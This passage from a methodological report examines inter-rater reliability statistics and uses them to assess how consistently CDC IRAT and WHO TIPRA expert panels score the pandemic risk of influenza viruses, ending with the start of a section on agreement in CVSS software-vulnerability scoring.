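Both figures are correct. The average's reliability is relevant if a panel will always produce the score, and a single rater's reliability is relevant if one auditor will fill in the rubric alone. Shrout and Fleiss describe a researcher who confused the two. Thirty observers had rated people's interpersonal warmth, and the reliability of their average was 0.90. The researcher correctly reported that figure but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30.

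A high reliability figure for an average score also gives some reason to expect another panel to produce similar averages, but only if both panels' members come from the same pool and their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove an error that all members share, such as one caused by a misleading briefing, and the reliability calculated from their scores will not reveal it.

### Krippendorff's alpha

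Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores that different raters gave to the same case. D_e is the disagreement we would expect if the scores had nothing to do with the cases. To estimate D_e, the analyst pools all the scores and compares every pair. For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference.

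Raters C and D always differ by 2 points on the same model, so D_o is 4. Their six scores make 15 possible pairs, with an average squared difference of 8.8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 8.8, or 0.55, which is lower than the ICC of 0.67 for absolute agreement. For the 20 models that Raters A and B sorted, alpha is −0.08. It stays at −0.08 if Rater A gives all four "high" labels, because the pooled labels are the same whoever gave them. Unlike kappa, alpha therefore does not rise when one rater is stricter.

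Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers rate twelve items, but 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. The calculation uses every rating that can be paired with another rating of the same item, so it leaves out only the rating of the one item that was rated once.

The analyst must also choose how to measure the distance between two scores. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rate how newspaper articles portray a political candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Treating the four points as unrelated categories gives an alpha of 0.48. Treating them as a ranking gives 0.76, because most disagreements are by only one step. A ranking clearly fits this scale better, but the size of the difference is a good reason to choose the measure before seeing the results.

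### When raters talk to each other

All these statistics assume that raters work separately from the same written instructions. Their agreement is then evidence that other people with the same instructions would give similar scores. Raters who discuss the cases first may agree because one of them was persuasive, was senior or spoke first, and another group might settle on different scores.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note on measuring agreement in that research software, Krippendorff warns that letting raters discuss their instructions or settle doubts by consensus produces "deceptively higher" agreement. He gives the same warning about choosing raters who know each other well or have a stake in the outcome, and about training raters in ways that nobody writes down. All of these problems could arise in a specialist field where a few dozen people know one another.

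Discussion may still improve the scores, because an expert who missed an important study should change their score when a colleague mentions it. But the revised scores no longer show how well the rubric works for people who have not had that discussion. A panel can measure reliability and still benefit from discussion if it records everyone's scores beforehand, calculates reliability from those, and collects final scores afterwards. For the IRAT, that would mean using the first-round scores, because experts see a summary of them before the second round.

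### When raters score different things

Ratings are easiest to analyse when every rater scores every case. Real panels often divide the work, and then a case may receive a low score either because it is less dangerous or because its raters tend to give lower scores. For example, if Rater C had scored only Model 3 and Rater D had scored only Model 2, both models would have received a 7, although both raters consider Model 3 more dangerous.

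If the groups overlap, with some raters scoring several of the same cases, an analyst can estimate how strict each rater is. Ten Hove and colleagues give formulas for this situation and show that as the overlap shrinks, so does the difference between consistency and absolute agreement, because the raters' strictness also affects how the cases rank. With no overlap, an analyst cannot separate a rater's strictness from other errors, and if each case has only one rater, the analyst cannot estimate reliability.

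If the auditors for the six companies in the White House accord don't score at least some of the same models, nobody will be able to tell whether one company's models are safer or its auditor is more lenient.

Reliability is also harder to measure for the IRAT because each expert scores only some of the ten elements. An analyst could calculate reliability for one element at a time, given several viruses and at least two experts for each. But no expert produces a total that could be compared with another's, so measuring how repeatable the total is requires a second panel.

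### When the cases are alike

Reliability compares the differences between raters with the differences between cases, so it falls when the cases become more similar, even if the raters are as careful as before. Suppose the raters' errors have a variance of 1. If the cases have a variance of 4, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. If the cases have a variance of only 0.25, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20.

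Hallgren illustrates this with raters who score therapists' empathy from 1 to 5. The raters may achieve good reliability with therapists from an ordinary clinic. At a clinic whose therapists all have special training in empathy, nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, and reliability drops.

Evaluators who score only the newest AI models might have the same problem, since those models may have similar abilities. A low coefficient would show that the evaluators cannot tell these models apart, but their scores for each model could still be close. Adding easy cases can also raise a coefficient. For example, including the CDC's low-scoring duck virus from 1996 would make almost any influenza panel look more reliable. A study should therefore describe its cases and report both the coefficient and the typical gap between raters in points.

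Koo and Li suggest using at least 30 varied cases and three raters where possible. The CDC's entire list has only 27 viruses.

### How much agreement is enough

Researchers have proposed several sets of labels for levels of reliability. Hallgren describes three of the best-known, by Landis and Koch, Krippendorff, and Cicchetti, and Koo and Li offer their own. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, a study of a tool for recording behaviour, uses a stricter set by McHugh.

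| Author | Statistic | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| McHugh | Kappa | 0.21–0.40 minimal; 0.41–0.60 weak; 0.61–0.80 moderate; 0.81–0.90 strong; higher values excellent |
| Krippendorff | Kappa or alpha | Below 0.67 discount the conclusions; 0.67–0.80 tentative conclusions; above 0.80 definite conclusions |
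| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent |

These cut-offs are conventions that vary by source. Landis and Koch call a kappa of 0.65 "substantial", McHugh calls it "moderate", and Krippendorff would discount any conclusions based on it. Cicchetti calls an ICC of 0.65 "good", while Koo and Li call it "moderate" and say that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist.

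Each coefficient is also an estimate, and small studies estimate it poorly. Koo and Li therefore apply their labels to the whole confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data. In the newspaper example, alpha is 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff calculate about a 1 percent chance that the true value falls below the lower standard of 0.70, and about a 95 percent chance that it falls below the higher standard of 0.80.

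Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that the level of agreement needed depends on how the scores will be used. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) applies that principle to AI evaluation and argues that the Landis and Koch labels have "no special authority" there. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that determine whether a company may deploy a model. These thresholds are also a proposal, and many evaluations do not report enough information to apply them. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic.

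## How far influenza experts agree when they score viruses

Neither the CDC nor the World Health Organization (WHO) appears to have published a rater-agreement statistic (a kappa, an intraclass correlation or an alpha) for its influenza tool. Burke and Trock review fourteen CDC assessments, and *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the eleven that WHO panels made with TIPRA between 2016 and 2022, but neither review reports one. The published evidence on agreement consists of one chart of individual scores, short remarks about the elements on which experts differed, and one comparison between the two tools.

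### Disagreement inside CDC panels

The chart in Burke and Trock's paper shows every expert's point score for A/Hong Kong/125/2017, an H7N9 virus that the CDC assessed in May 2017, with larger circles where several experts gave the same number. Readers can see how far apart the experts were on each element, but they cannot calculate the usual reliability figure because the chart covers only one virus. An analyst could calculate an alpha by treating the ten elements as the cases, but it would show only whether experts score one element differently from another.

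The CDC's later reports have no such chart. They name the elements on which scores varied and give the spread in words.

| Virus and date of scoring | Elements on which scores varied | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| H9N2 from poultry, July 2019 | Genomic variation, antigenic relatedness | Moderate to high |
| H1N1 from pigs, July 2020 | None | – |
| H5N1 from a wild duck, March 2022 | Disease severity | Low to high |
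| H5N1 from the Texas patient, June 2024 | Global distribution, transmission in laboratory animals | Moderate to high |
| H5N1 from California, March 2025 | Human infections, infections in animals | Moderate to high |
| H5N1 from Washington, March 2025 | Human infections, disease severity, global distribution | Moderate to high |

Expert scores described as "moderate to high" could be 7 and 8, or 4 and 10. For the H9N2 virus, the CDC recalculated the impact score with the lowest and then the highest expert score for antigenic relatedness, and the total rose from 5.7 to 6.1. Antigenic relatedness has a weight of only 0.0846 in the impact score, so even this small change means the two experts must have been roughly four to six points apart on a ten-point scale.

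The experts in these reports disagreed most about disease severity, which makes up 29 percent of the impact score. In March 2022, the only known human infection with the new H5N1 virus had caused no symptoms, and the results from animals were limited and inconsistent. Some experts rated severity low and others rated it high, with an average of 4.67. The CDC reported that the virus stayed in the moderate category whichever extreme it used. But replacing the average with a 3, the top of the low band, gives an impact score of 4.6, and replacing it with an 8, the bottom of the high band, gives 6.1. The disagreement could therefore change the impact score by at least 1.5 points, which is more than the difference between this virus (5.1) and the Texas virus two years later (6.1).

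The same problem affects the California and Washington viruses, whose CDC emergence scores differ by only 0.38 points. A disagreement between scores of 7 and 8 on human infections would change the total by 0.3 points, and one between 4 and 10 would change it by 1.8.

Each element also has few raters. The CDC's reports do not give the number of raters, but the averages indicate the smallest possible number if experts score in whole numbers. An average of 8.33 requires at least three experts, and 9.14 requires at least seven. All the averages from 2020 and 2022 fit groups of three to five. In a group of three, one expert who changes a score from 3 to 8 raises the average by 1.7 points. If a single expert's scores had a reliability of 0.40, the average of three experts' scores would have a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.82 for seven.

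The CDC publishes the experts' confidence in the data. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.4 for the wild-duck virus and 2.26 for the Texas virus, for which the CDC reports ratings across the whole scale. Experts can agree even when their confidence is low. When the CDC first scored H7N9 in April 2013, experts had very little information about its spread among animals and gave low confidence scores for that spread, but Burke and Trock report that the experts generally agreed on the risk. Experts who lack data may all rely on the same assumption.

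The steady yearly scores for H7N9 are better evidence that the scoring is stable than that experts agree. The CDC organised every round, used the same criteria each time and drew on government specialists who could have known the earlier results.

### The World Health Organization's version

TIPRA, which the WHO updated in 2020, has the same scoring scale, risk bands and weighting formula as the IRAT. The IRAT uses all ten elements for both questions, while TIPRA uses seven for likelihood (its name for the emergence question) and five for impact.

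| TIPRA risk element | Likelihood weight | Impact weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human infection | 0.370 | – |
| Population immunity | 0.228 | 0.257 |
| Transmission in animal models | 0.156 | – |
| Receptor binding | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| Genomic characteristics | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Infection in animals | 0.044 | – |
| Geographical distribution in animals | 0.020 | – |
| Disease severity | – | 0.457 |
| Susceptibility to antiviral treatment | – | 0.157 |

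In TIPRA, experts score population immunity separately for each question, which brings the number of elements to ten. TIPRA has no element for how closely a virus resembles existing vaccines. With fewer elements in the total, the most heavily weighted element counts for more, and disease severity makes up 46 percent of the impact score.

Members of the international panel have come from WHO collaborating centres and regional offices, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and research institutes. Before the panel scores a virus, WHO staff write a profile that summarises the data for each element, and experts can correct it or add unpublished results. Everyone therefore starts from the same document, which should remove one common cause of disagreement.

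The experts then score independently and give written reasons, upper and lower bounds, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. WHO staff calculate preliminary totals and hold a teleconference, where the experts explain their scores and check outliers for possible bias. The experts can then revise their scores. Because those with unusual scores have to defend them to colleagues, the final scores may be closer together than the independent ones. In the CDC's procedure, experts only see one another's reasons in writing, without names.

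Some scores still differed widely after the call. In June 2022, the panel assessed the 1C lineage of swine H1 viruses, which came from birds and now circulates in pigs in Europe and Asia. Experts agreed that the viruses had adapted to mammals, but their population immunity scores for the likelihood question ranged from 3 to 9, averaging 5.22. Blood tests had found that some people had antibodies that reacted with these viruses, and the experts disagreed about how much protection those antibodies gave. The likelihood total would have been 5.5 if every expert had scored population immunity 3, and 6.9 if every expert had scored it 9.

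Most of the other disagreements that Yamaji and colleagues describe are also about how to interpret a result. In 2019, experts interpreted studies of an H9N2 virus in miniature pigs differently, so their scores for transmission varied widely and their confidence was low. In 2020, scores for antiviral treatment of an H5N1 virus varied mainly because one study had found reduced susceptibility in several viruses from wild birds. Clearer scoring criteria might resolve disagreements about how much weight to give a single study, but could not resolve those about how well a particular antibody protects people.

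Yamaji and colleagues argue that such differences should stay in the record. They write that the WHO "accepted and valued" score discrepancies because these reflected scarce data and varying interpretations at the time. They describe the total scores on the WHO's risk chart as a middle ground between diverse opinions, and advise readers to look at the range of scores and the confidence ratings as well. Yet they also credit TIPRA's consensus-based procedure with reducing subjectivity. The two aims conflict to some extent, because discussion that brings experts closer to agreement also removes some of the differences a reader would want to see.

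### Two panels, seven viruses

The only published comparison between panels is one sentence in the WHO paper. Yamaji and colleagues report that six of seven viruses were "assessed similarly with both tools", with the swine 1C virus as the exception. They don't define "similarly" or list the seven pairs in the main text, but refer readers to an appendix.

Both agencies' totals are public, so readers can match assessments by type of virus and date. Global & Disaster Medicine's *Summary of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Results* (2018), a copy of a CDC table, gives the older IRAT scores. The seven pairs in the table below may not exactly match those the WHO compared. For example, for the H5 viruses of clade 2.3.4.4b, the table below uses the CDC's score for the wild-duck H5N1 virus, but the CDC also assessed an H5N8 virus from that clade in March 2021.

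| Virus | IRAT date | TIPRA date | IRAT emergence | TIPRA likelihood | IRAT impact | TIPRA impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N6 | Apr 2016 | Apr 2016 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| H7N9, 2016 | Apr 2016 | Sep 2016 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| H7N9, 2017 | May 2017 | Dec 2017 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| H9N2, Y280 lineage | Jul 2019 | Mar 2019 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| H9N2, G1 lineage | Feb 2014 | Mar 2019 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
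| H5, clade 2.3.4.4b | Mar 2022 | Jun 2021 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Swine H1, 1C lineage | Jul 2020 | Jun 2022 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 |

All 28 scores fall in the moderate band, 4.0 to 7.9. If "similarly" meant "in the same category", the result on these scores would have been seven out of seven. The WHO must have used a stricter test, perhaps one based on the distance between totals or on overlapping ranges.

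For every virus except the swine virus, the two panels' emergence scores were within about 0.7 points of each other. Their impact scores differed more, by up to 1.1 points. The WHO panel gave higher impact scores than the CDC panel to the H5N6 and H7N9 viruses, which had killed many of the people known to be infected, and lower scores to the rest. TIPRA gives more weight to disease severity, which would tend to produce that pattern.

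The swine virus is an exception that matters a lot to the ranking. Its 7.5 was the highest emergence score the CDC had given any virus, but the WHO panel's 6.0 put it level with one of the H9N2 viruses and well below H7N9. The two tools would have given officials different answers about which virus was most likely to start a pandemic.

### Where the panels parted

The gap must come from the experts' scores rather than the different sets of weights. Applying TIPRA's weights to the CDC's average scores for the swine virus gives 7.6 for emergence and 7.0 for impact, close to the CDC's own totals. The table compares the nine elements the tools share, for the swine virus and for an H9N2 virus that the two panels assessed four months apart.

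| Risk element | H9N2 Y280, IRAT | H9N2 Y280, TIPRA | Swine 1C, IRAT | Swine 1C, TIPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.8 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Population immunity | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Transmission in animals | 8.0 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Receptor binding | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Genomic variation | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Infections in animals | 6.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Global distribution | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
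| Disease severity | 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Antiviral treatment | 4.8 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 2.1 |

For the swine virus, the two panels gave almost the same scores for receptor binding, genomic variation and infections in animals. Population immunity accounts for nearly half of the gap between their emergence scores, and human infections and transmission account for most of the rest. The CDC panel judged that fewer than 10 percent of people had existing immunity and rated the risk high. It reported no variability on any element, "suggesting consistent interpretation of the available data". Two years later, the WHO's experts gave population immunity scores from 3 to 9, with an average about three points lower than the CDC's. The CDC's assessment alone would not have shown readers that experts could disagree so much about this element.

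Differences of opinion explain only part of the gap. The CDC scored one strain and the WHO scored a whole lineage, and the WHO panel had two more years of research. The tools also define their elements differently, as Burke and Trock point out, and this probably explains the different scores for antiviral treatment. The swine virus and the H9N2 virus had signs of resistance to the older M2 blockers but not to newer drugs. The CDC's experts rated both viruses moderate on this element, as the IRAT's criteria require, while the WHO's experts rated both low. Since the same difference appears for two viruses, TIPRA's criteria probably give less weight to M2 blocker resistance.

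In the H9N2 columns, the two panels' emergence scores are close, at 6.2 and 6.0, but their averages differ by more than a point on five of the nine elements, compared with six for the swine virus. Yamaji and colleagues use the same threshold to identify the elements on which the two H9N2 lineages differed. CDC experts scored transmission 2.8 points higher than the WHO's experts did, but population immunity 1.2 points lower. Because population immunity has a fairly large weight, much of the difference cancelled out in the total. This might not matter to a user who needs only the total, but someone deciding whether to commission animal experiments or blood surveys would get different advice from the two panels.

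### What seven comparisons can support

Six out of seven is 86 percent, but with so few cases the true rate of "similar" assessments could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 percent to nearly 100 percent. The 86 percent is also not corrected for chance agreement, which matters here because most viruses in the comparison have middling scores.

The matched totals allow a rough calculation of agreement, which neither agency has published. For the seven pairs in the table, the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.76 for emergence and 0.66 for impact. Koo and Li would call the first good and the second moderate. But the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.95 for emergence and from about 0 to 0.93 for impact, so the data are consistent with almost anything from poor to excellent agreement. Two of the seven pairs are also for closely related H7N9 viruses, so there are effectively fewer than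 seven independent comparisons.

The panels were not fully separate either. The CDC houses one of the WHO collaborating centres on influenza, and experts from those centres take part in TIPRA, so some people may have scored the same virus for both agencies. The panels also draw on the same research. *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports on H5N1 highly pathogenic avian influenza*, from an influenza research network, describes data packages designed for both the IRAT and TIPRA. Shared members and data would make the two panels' scores more alike, while different strains, dates and definitions would make them less alike. Seven pairs of scores are too few to separate these effects.

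In a better test, two panels with no members in common would score the same strain using the same criteria and evidence, and would record their scores before any discussion. Neither agency appears to have published such a test.

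## What an influenza score means

Even if every expert on every panel gave a virus the same scores, readers would still need to know what its total measures. The scale has no units, and an emergence score of 6 does not mean that a virus has a 60 percent chance of causing a pandemic or is twice as dangerous as one that scores 3.

In 2012, the CDC described the IRAT as "an evaluative tool, not a predictive tool". Its current page calls the tool "qualitative in nature" and offers the scores as a way to rank and compare viruses. Burke and Trock call it a "common misconception" that the IRAT identifies the next pandemic virus. Trock and colleagues warned that the numbers could suggest unfounded precision, and they want decision-makers reminded that the scores are only "semiquantitative".

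Ranking viruses is a more modest aim than prediction, but the order can still change depending on how the ten scores are combined.

### Elements that rise together

The designers wanted the elements to be independent, but the CDC relied on links between them when it guessed H7N9's missing transmission score in 2013. Burke and Trock report a "significant correlation" between transmission and three other elements: receptor binding, genomic variation and human infections. They do not say how strong the correlation was. Transmission and these three elements together carry 69 percent of the emergence weight.

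Across the eleven TIPRA assessments that Yamaji and colleagues report, average scores for receptor binding have a correlation of 0.81 with those for transmission and 0.91 with those for genomic characteristics, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. These estimates are rough because some of the assessments cover closely related viruses, but the pattern makes biological sense, since a virus that has adapted to mammals will tend to score high on all three elements.

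Because of this correlation, the ten elements provide fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence, and the total may count one underlying property several times, though correlation alone does not make a weighted total wrong. If adaptation to mammals raised all four correlated scores by two points, the emergence total would rise by 1.4. The weights do not correct for this, because the formula that sets them uses only the order of the elements.

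### High scores that offset low ones

The IRAT adds its weighted scores, so a low score on one element can offset a high score on another. Yamaji and colleagues describe this effect in TIPRA's 2020 assessment of an H5N1 virus. The virus scored relatively high for human infections and population immunity, but its lack of adaptation to mammals offset those scores.

The scoring method lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another. This is harder to defend if a pandemic requires several conditions to be met together. Lipsitch, Barclay and colleagues (2016), in *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment*, describe pandemic emergence as a series of steps. A virus must spread among animals that people encounter, infect someone, multiply enough to make that person infectious, pass to other people and then reach distant populations. The probability of a pandemic is the product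 of the probabilities of these steps, so if one step is almost impossible, a pandemic is too.

Suppose a virus scored 1 on population immunity, because nearly everyone was already immune, and 10 on the other nine elements. Its emergence total would be 9.0, well inside the high category, even though it could infect very few people.

The top three elements carry 63 percent of the emergence weight, which reduces the problem for those three but does not remove it. A virus with the lowest possible score on human infections, transmission and receptor binding, and a 10 on the other seven, would total 4.3. A virus with the opposite scores would total 6.7, and the CDC would call both viruses moderate.

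Multiplying the scores would create a different problem. Lipsitch and colleagues stress that adaptation to humans is a matter of degree and that a virus may start a pandemic before it has fully adapted. Multiplication would give such a virus a very low total because it scored low on a trait it might soon acquire, while addition would keep it on the list.

### Steps of unknown size

Averaging also treats every one-point step on the scale as equal, but the criteria define only three bands, not the distance between scores. For antiviral treatment, the step from 3 to 4 means that a virus resists an older class of drugs, and the step from 7 to 8 means that it resists a drug from a newer class. The step from 4 to 5 has no definition.

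If the steps are unequal, the ranking could change. Suppose Virus A scores 5 on each of two equally important elements, and Virus B scores 2 and 7. Virus A has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.5. But if each extra point doubled the risk, Virus A's scores would stand for 32 units of risk each, and Virus B's for 4 and 128. Virus B would then have the higher average, 66 against 32.

The risks of rare events may well differ by multiples like these. Lipsitch and colleagues suggest that even perfect knowledge of the relevant viral traits might only separate strains with a low pandemic risk, say 0.1 percent a year, from strains with a risk below 0.01 percent. Nobody knows whether such a tenfold difference would change an IRAT score by one point or five.

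### A wide middle band

Averaging pulls totals towards the middle of the scale. In TIPRA's eleven assessments, average scores for single elements ranged from 1.6 to 10, but totals ranged only from 4.2 to 7.7. Every virus was therefore rated moderate (4.0 to 7.9) on both questions. The H5 viruses the panel assessed in June 2021 had caused seven known human infections, all without symptoms. The H7N9 viruses it assessed in 2016 had killed 40 percent of known patients. Their impact scores, 4.2 and 7.5, were both moderate.

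A stable category is therefore weak evidence that the score is precise. The CDC often reports that a virus stays moderate when it recalculates the total with extreme scores, and H7N9 stayed moderate in April 2013 whether its missing transmission score was set to 1 or 10. But a total of 6 can move by almost two points in either direction without leaving the moderate band, so these checks are useful to someone who only uses the label but give no reason to trust the difference between a 5.6 and a 5.8.

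Risk analysts call this loss of detail "range compression". *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines it in risk matrices, tables that assign hazards a priority based on their frequency and severity. (This is Louis Anthony Cox, not Nancy Cox, who helped design the IRAT.) Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 percent. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories themselves.

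Risk matrices can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix counts any chance above 50 percent and any loss above $50 million as high. A 51 percent chance of losing $51 million gets the top rating, while a 49 percent chance of losing $100 million gets a lower one, although its expected loss is nearly twice as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard produces such a reversal for two environmental hazards. Matrices perform worst when common hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Cox calls them "worse than useless" in that situation because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

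The CDC publishes IRAT scores to two decimal places and does not merge emergence and impact into a single priority, so the IRAT is not a risk matrix and Cox's criticism applies mainly to its labels. There is also no clear sign of Cox's worst case, in which frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Across TIPRA's eleven assessments, likelihood and impact scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.4. But these are experts' scores, and Cox's result concerns the real frequencies and severities, which nobody knows for influenza.

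### Scoring the 2009 pandemic in retrospect

Influenza risk scores are difficult to test against later events because major pandemics occur only about three times a century. *Improving pandemic influenza risk assessment* (Russell, Kasson and colleagues, 2014) quotes Harvey Fineberg, who analysed the US response to a swine influenza scare in 1976, describing so few events as "ripe for over-interpretation". Collecting even ten test cases would take more than 300 years.

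The WHO has tested TIPRA on a past pandemic once, in April 2017. Experts scored a group of H1N1 viruses from North American pigs that had supplied six of the eight gene segments of the 2009 pandemic virus. They used information available before that pandemic, when the United States had reported six human infections with these viruses. The table compares the result with three other TIPRA assessments.

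| Virus | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor of the 2009 pandemic virus | 5.46–6.03 | 4.36 |
| H7N9, 2016 | 7.03 | 7.51 |
| H7N9, 2017 | 6.88 | 7.66 |
| H5N1, 2020 | 4.72 | 6.87 |

The precursor's likelihood score is a range because evidence about population immunity was so scarce that some experts gave that element a range from 4 to 7. It ranked sixth or seventh of the eleven assessments for likelihood and tenth for impact.

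Yamaji and colleagues call the exercise a "proof of principle" for TIPRA's validity, and the result offers some support. The precursor scored higher for likelihood than the H5N1 virus of 2020, although specialists before 2009 had paid much more attention to H5N1 viruses. The precursor's low impact score also fits a pandemic that was comparatively mild in most age groups.

But this is one case, and the experts knew that the virus had led to a pandemic, which may have made it hard to judge the earlier evidence as if they didn't. Yamaji and colleagues do not say what score would have counted as a failure, and a moderate rating means little when all the other viruses received one too. They also describe no scores for other animal viruses known in early 2009, so it is unclear how many viruses that never caused a pandemic would have scored just as high.

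### What specialists might have missed

Lipsitch and colleagues draw a less encouraging lesson from the same pandemic. Their review covers three viral traits: receptor binding, the acidity that triggers the virus's entry into a cell, and how efficiently the virus copies itself in human cells. They imagine that scientists had found the 2009 virus in pigs before it spread among people. Its receptor binding would have looked intermediate between that of bird and human viruses. Its response to acidity was outside the range of earlier human viruses, and it lacked the genetic markers then associated with efficient copying in human cells. They conclude that this evidence would have led specialists to rate the virus low risk, a false negative.

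The TIPRA experts, by contrast, gave the precursor an average of 7.91 for genomic characteristics, the highest of all eleven assessments. The two judgements are not strictly comparable, because the precursor was not identical to the pandemic virus and the TIPRA element may cover more than these markers. But hindsight could explain some of the difference, because scientists found the genetic changes that had adapted the 2009 virus to human cells only after the pandemic began.

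False alarms are even harder to identify. A dangerous strain may not cause a pandemic because of luck or lack of opportunity, so the absence of a pandemic does not prove that a high score was wrong.

Lipsitch and colleagues also ask how to interpret continuing human infections, the element with the largest weight in the IRAT's emergence score. Frequent infections might mean that a virus is getting closer to spreading between people, or that it has had many chances to do so and has not. Russell and colleagues, whose co-authors include Stephen Burke and Susan Trock of the CDC, note that nobody detected the viruses behind the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 or 2009 in people before they emerged in pandemic form. The case for giving human infections so much weight therefore rests more on intuition than on past pandemics. This history does not show that such infections are uninformative, because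 poor surveillance largely explains why the first three viruses were missed.

The weight also limits how high a virus can score. Experts gave the CDC's reference duck virus, which had never infected people, 2.33 for human infections. A virus with that score and a 10 on every other element would reach only 7.75 for emergence. If the next pandemic virus also goes undetected in people, the CDC's experts are unlikely to rate it high before it emerges.

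Burke and Trock replied to Lipsitch and colleagues in one paragraph of their 2018 paper. They treated the review as a case for adding its three traits to the IRAT, and answered that the tool already covers receptor binding and that the CDC would consider including the other two. Neither of those two traits has its own element in the CDC's current list. Burke and Trock did not discuss the false negative in their reply.

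Experts score a virus as it exists at the time of scoring, a problem that changing the list of elements would not solve. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that research limited to existing viruses neglects the evolution that drives pandemics. A strain with a modest score could be a few genetic changes away from a much more dangerous one.

### Ranking without forecasting

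The CDC's main defence is that ranking viruses is less demanding than forecasting pandemics. A forecaster who gives a virus a 2 percent chance of causing a pandemic has to get that number roughly right. An official with money for three vaccines only has to choose three of the more dangerous viruses, and a score without units could help with that if it improves on unaided judgement. The duck virus scored low on both questions, as the CDC expected, so the scores at least separate an obviously low-risk virus from the ones that worry specialists. However, officials mainly need help comparing the viruses in between.

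Russell and colleagues also value the IRAT for benefits that do not depend on its numbers, such as exposing gaps in knowledge. Lipsitch and colleagues expect that using viral traits to set priorities will improve decisions on average, even if it misses some dangerous strains. They also recommend measures that would help against whichever virus came next, such as faster vaccine production and stocks of antiviral drugs.

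Some critics would replace scoring with calculation. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, recommends simple quantitative models combined with managers' judgement. The European project FLURISK did this for influenza, using data on outbreaks, contact between people and livestock, and each virus's estimated ability to infect humans. But as Burke and Trock point out, it calculates only the risk that a virus will infect at least one person. It does not estimate pandemic risk, for which there is much less evidence.

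Working down even a correct ranking can waste resources when the benefits of different measures are correlated, as *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows. For example, if the two top-ranked viruses are close relatives, one vaccine may protect against both, and a second vaccine would do more good against a virus further down the list. The CDC partly allowed for this in 2014, when it asked which H5N1 viruses posed the greatest risk given the vaccines already in the stockpile. Similarity to existing vaccines carried 26 percent of the weight in that assessment, compared with 5 percent of the emergence weight and 8 percent of the impact weight in a standard one.

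The defence also fails when officials use a score for something other than comparison. In its summary of the 2024 assessment of the Texas virus, carried by the influenza organisation ESWI, the CDC said the results "validate the proactive, coordinated U.S. government response". Experts had scored the virus much like earlier H5N1 viruses. But whether the government was doing enough depended on the size of the risk, which the CDC says the IRAT does not measure precisely.

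## How well scoring panels agree in other fields

Researchers have measured agreement far more thoroughly in software security, research funding and occupational health than in influenza. Experts in these fields also score cases against written criteria, and some studies had separate panels score the same cases. Other methods test experts on questions with known answers, which also gives some evidence about accuracy.

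### Software vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public rubric for rating the severity of software flaws. Software makers, consultants and public databases use it, and its specification says that a score should not depend on who produces it.

In CVSS version 3.1, a scorer chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how hard an attack would be, such as whether the attacker can work over a network and whether another person has to do something first. A fifth, called Scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. The other three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. A published formula converts the eight choices into a score from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated "critical". Unlike IRAT experts, CVSS scorers never pick a number, so two people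 who make the same eight choices get the same score.

People who score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) often make different choices. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each from short descriptions. They concentrated on three metrics that experienced users had called troublesome, so the results describe the difficult parts of CVSS rather than the whole system. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when scorers agree perfectly and about 0 when their choices are as spread out as random ones.

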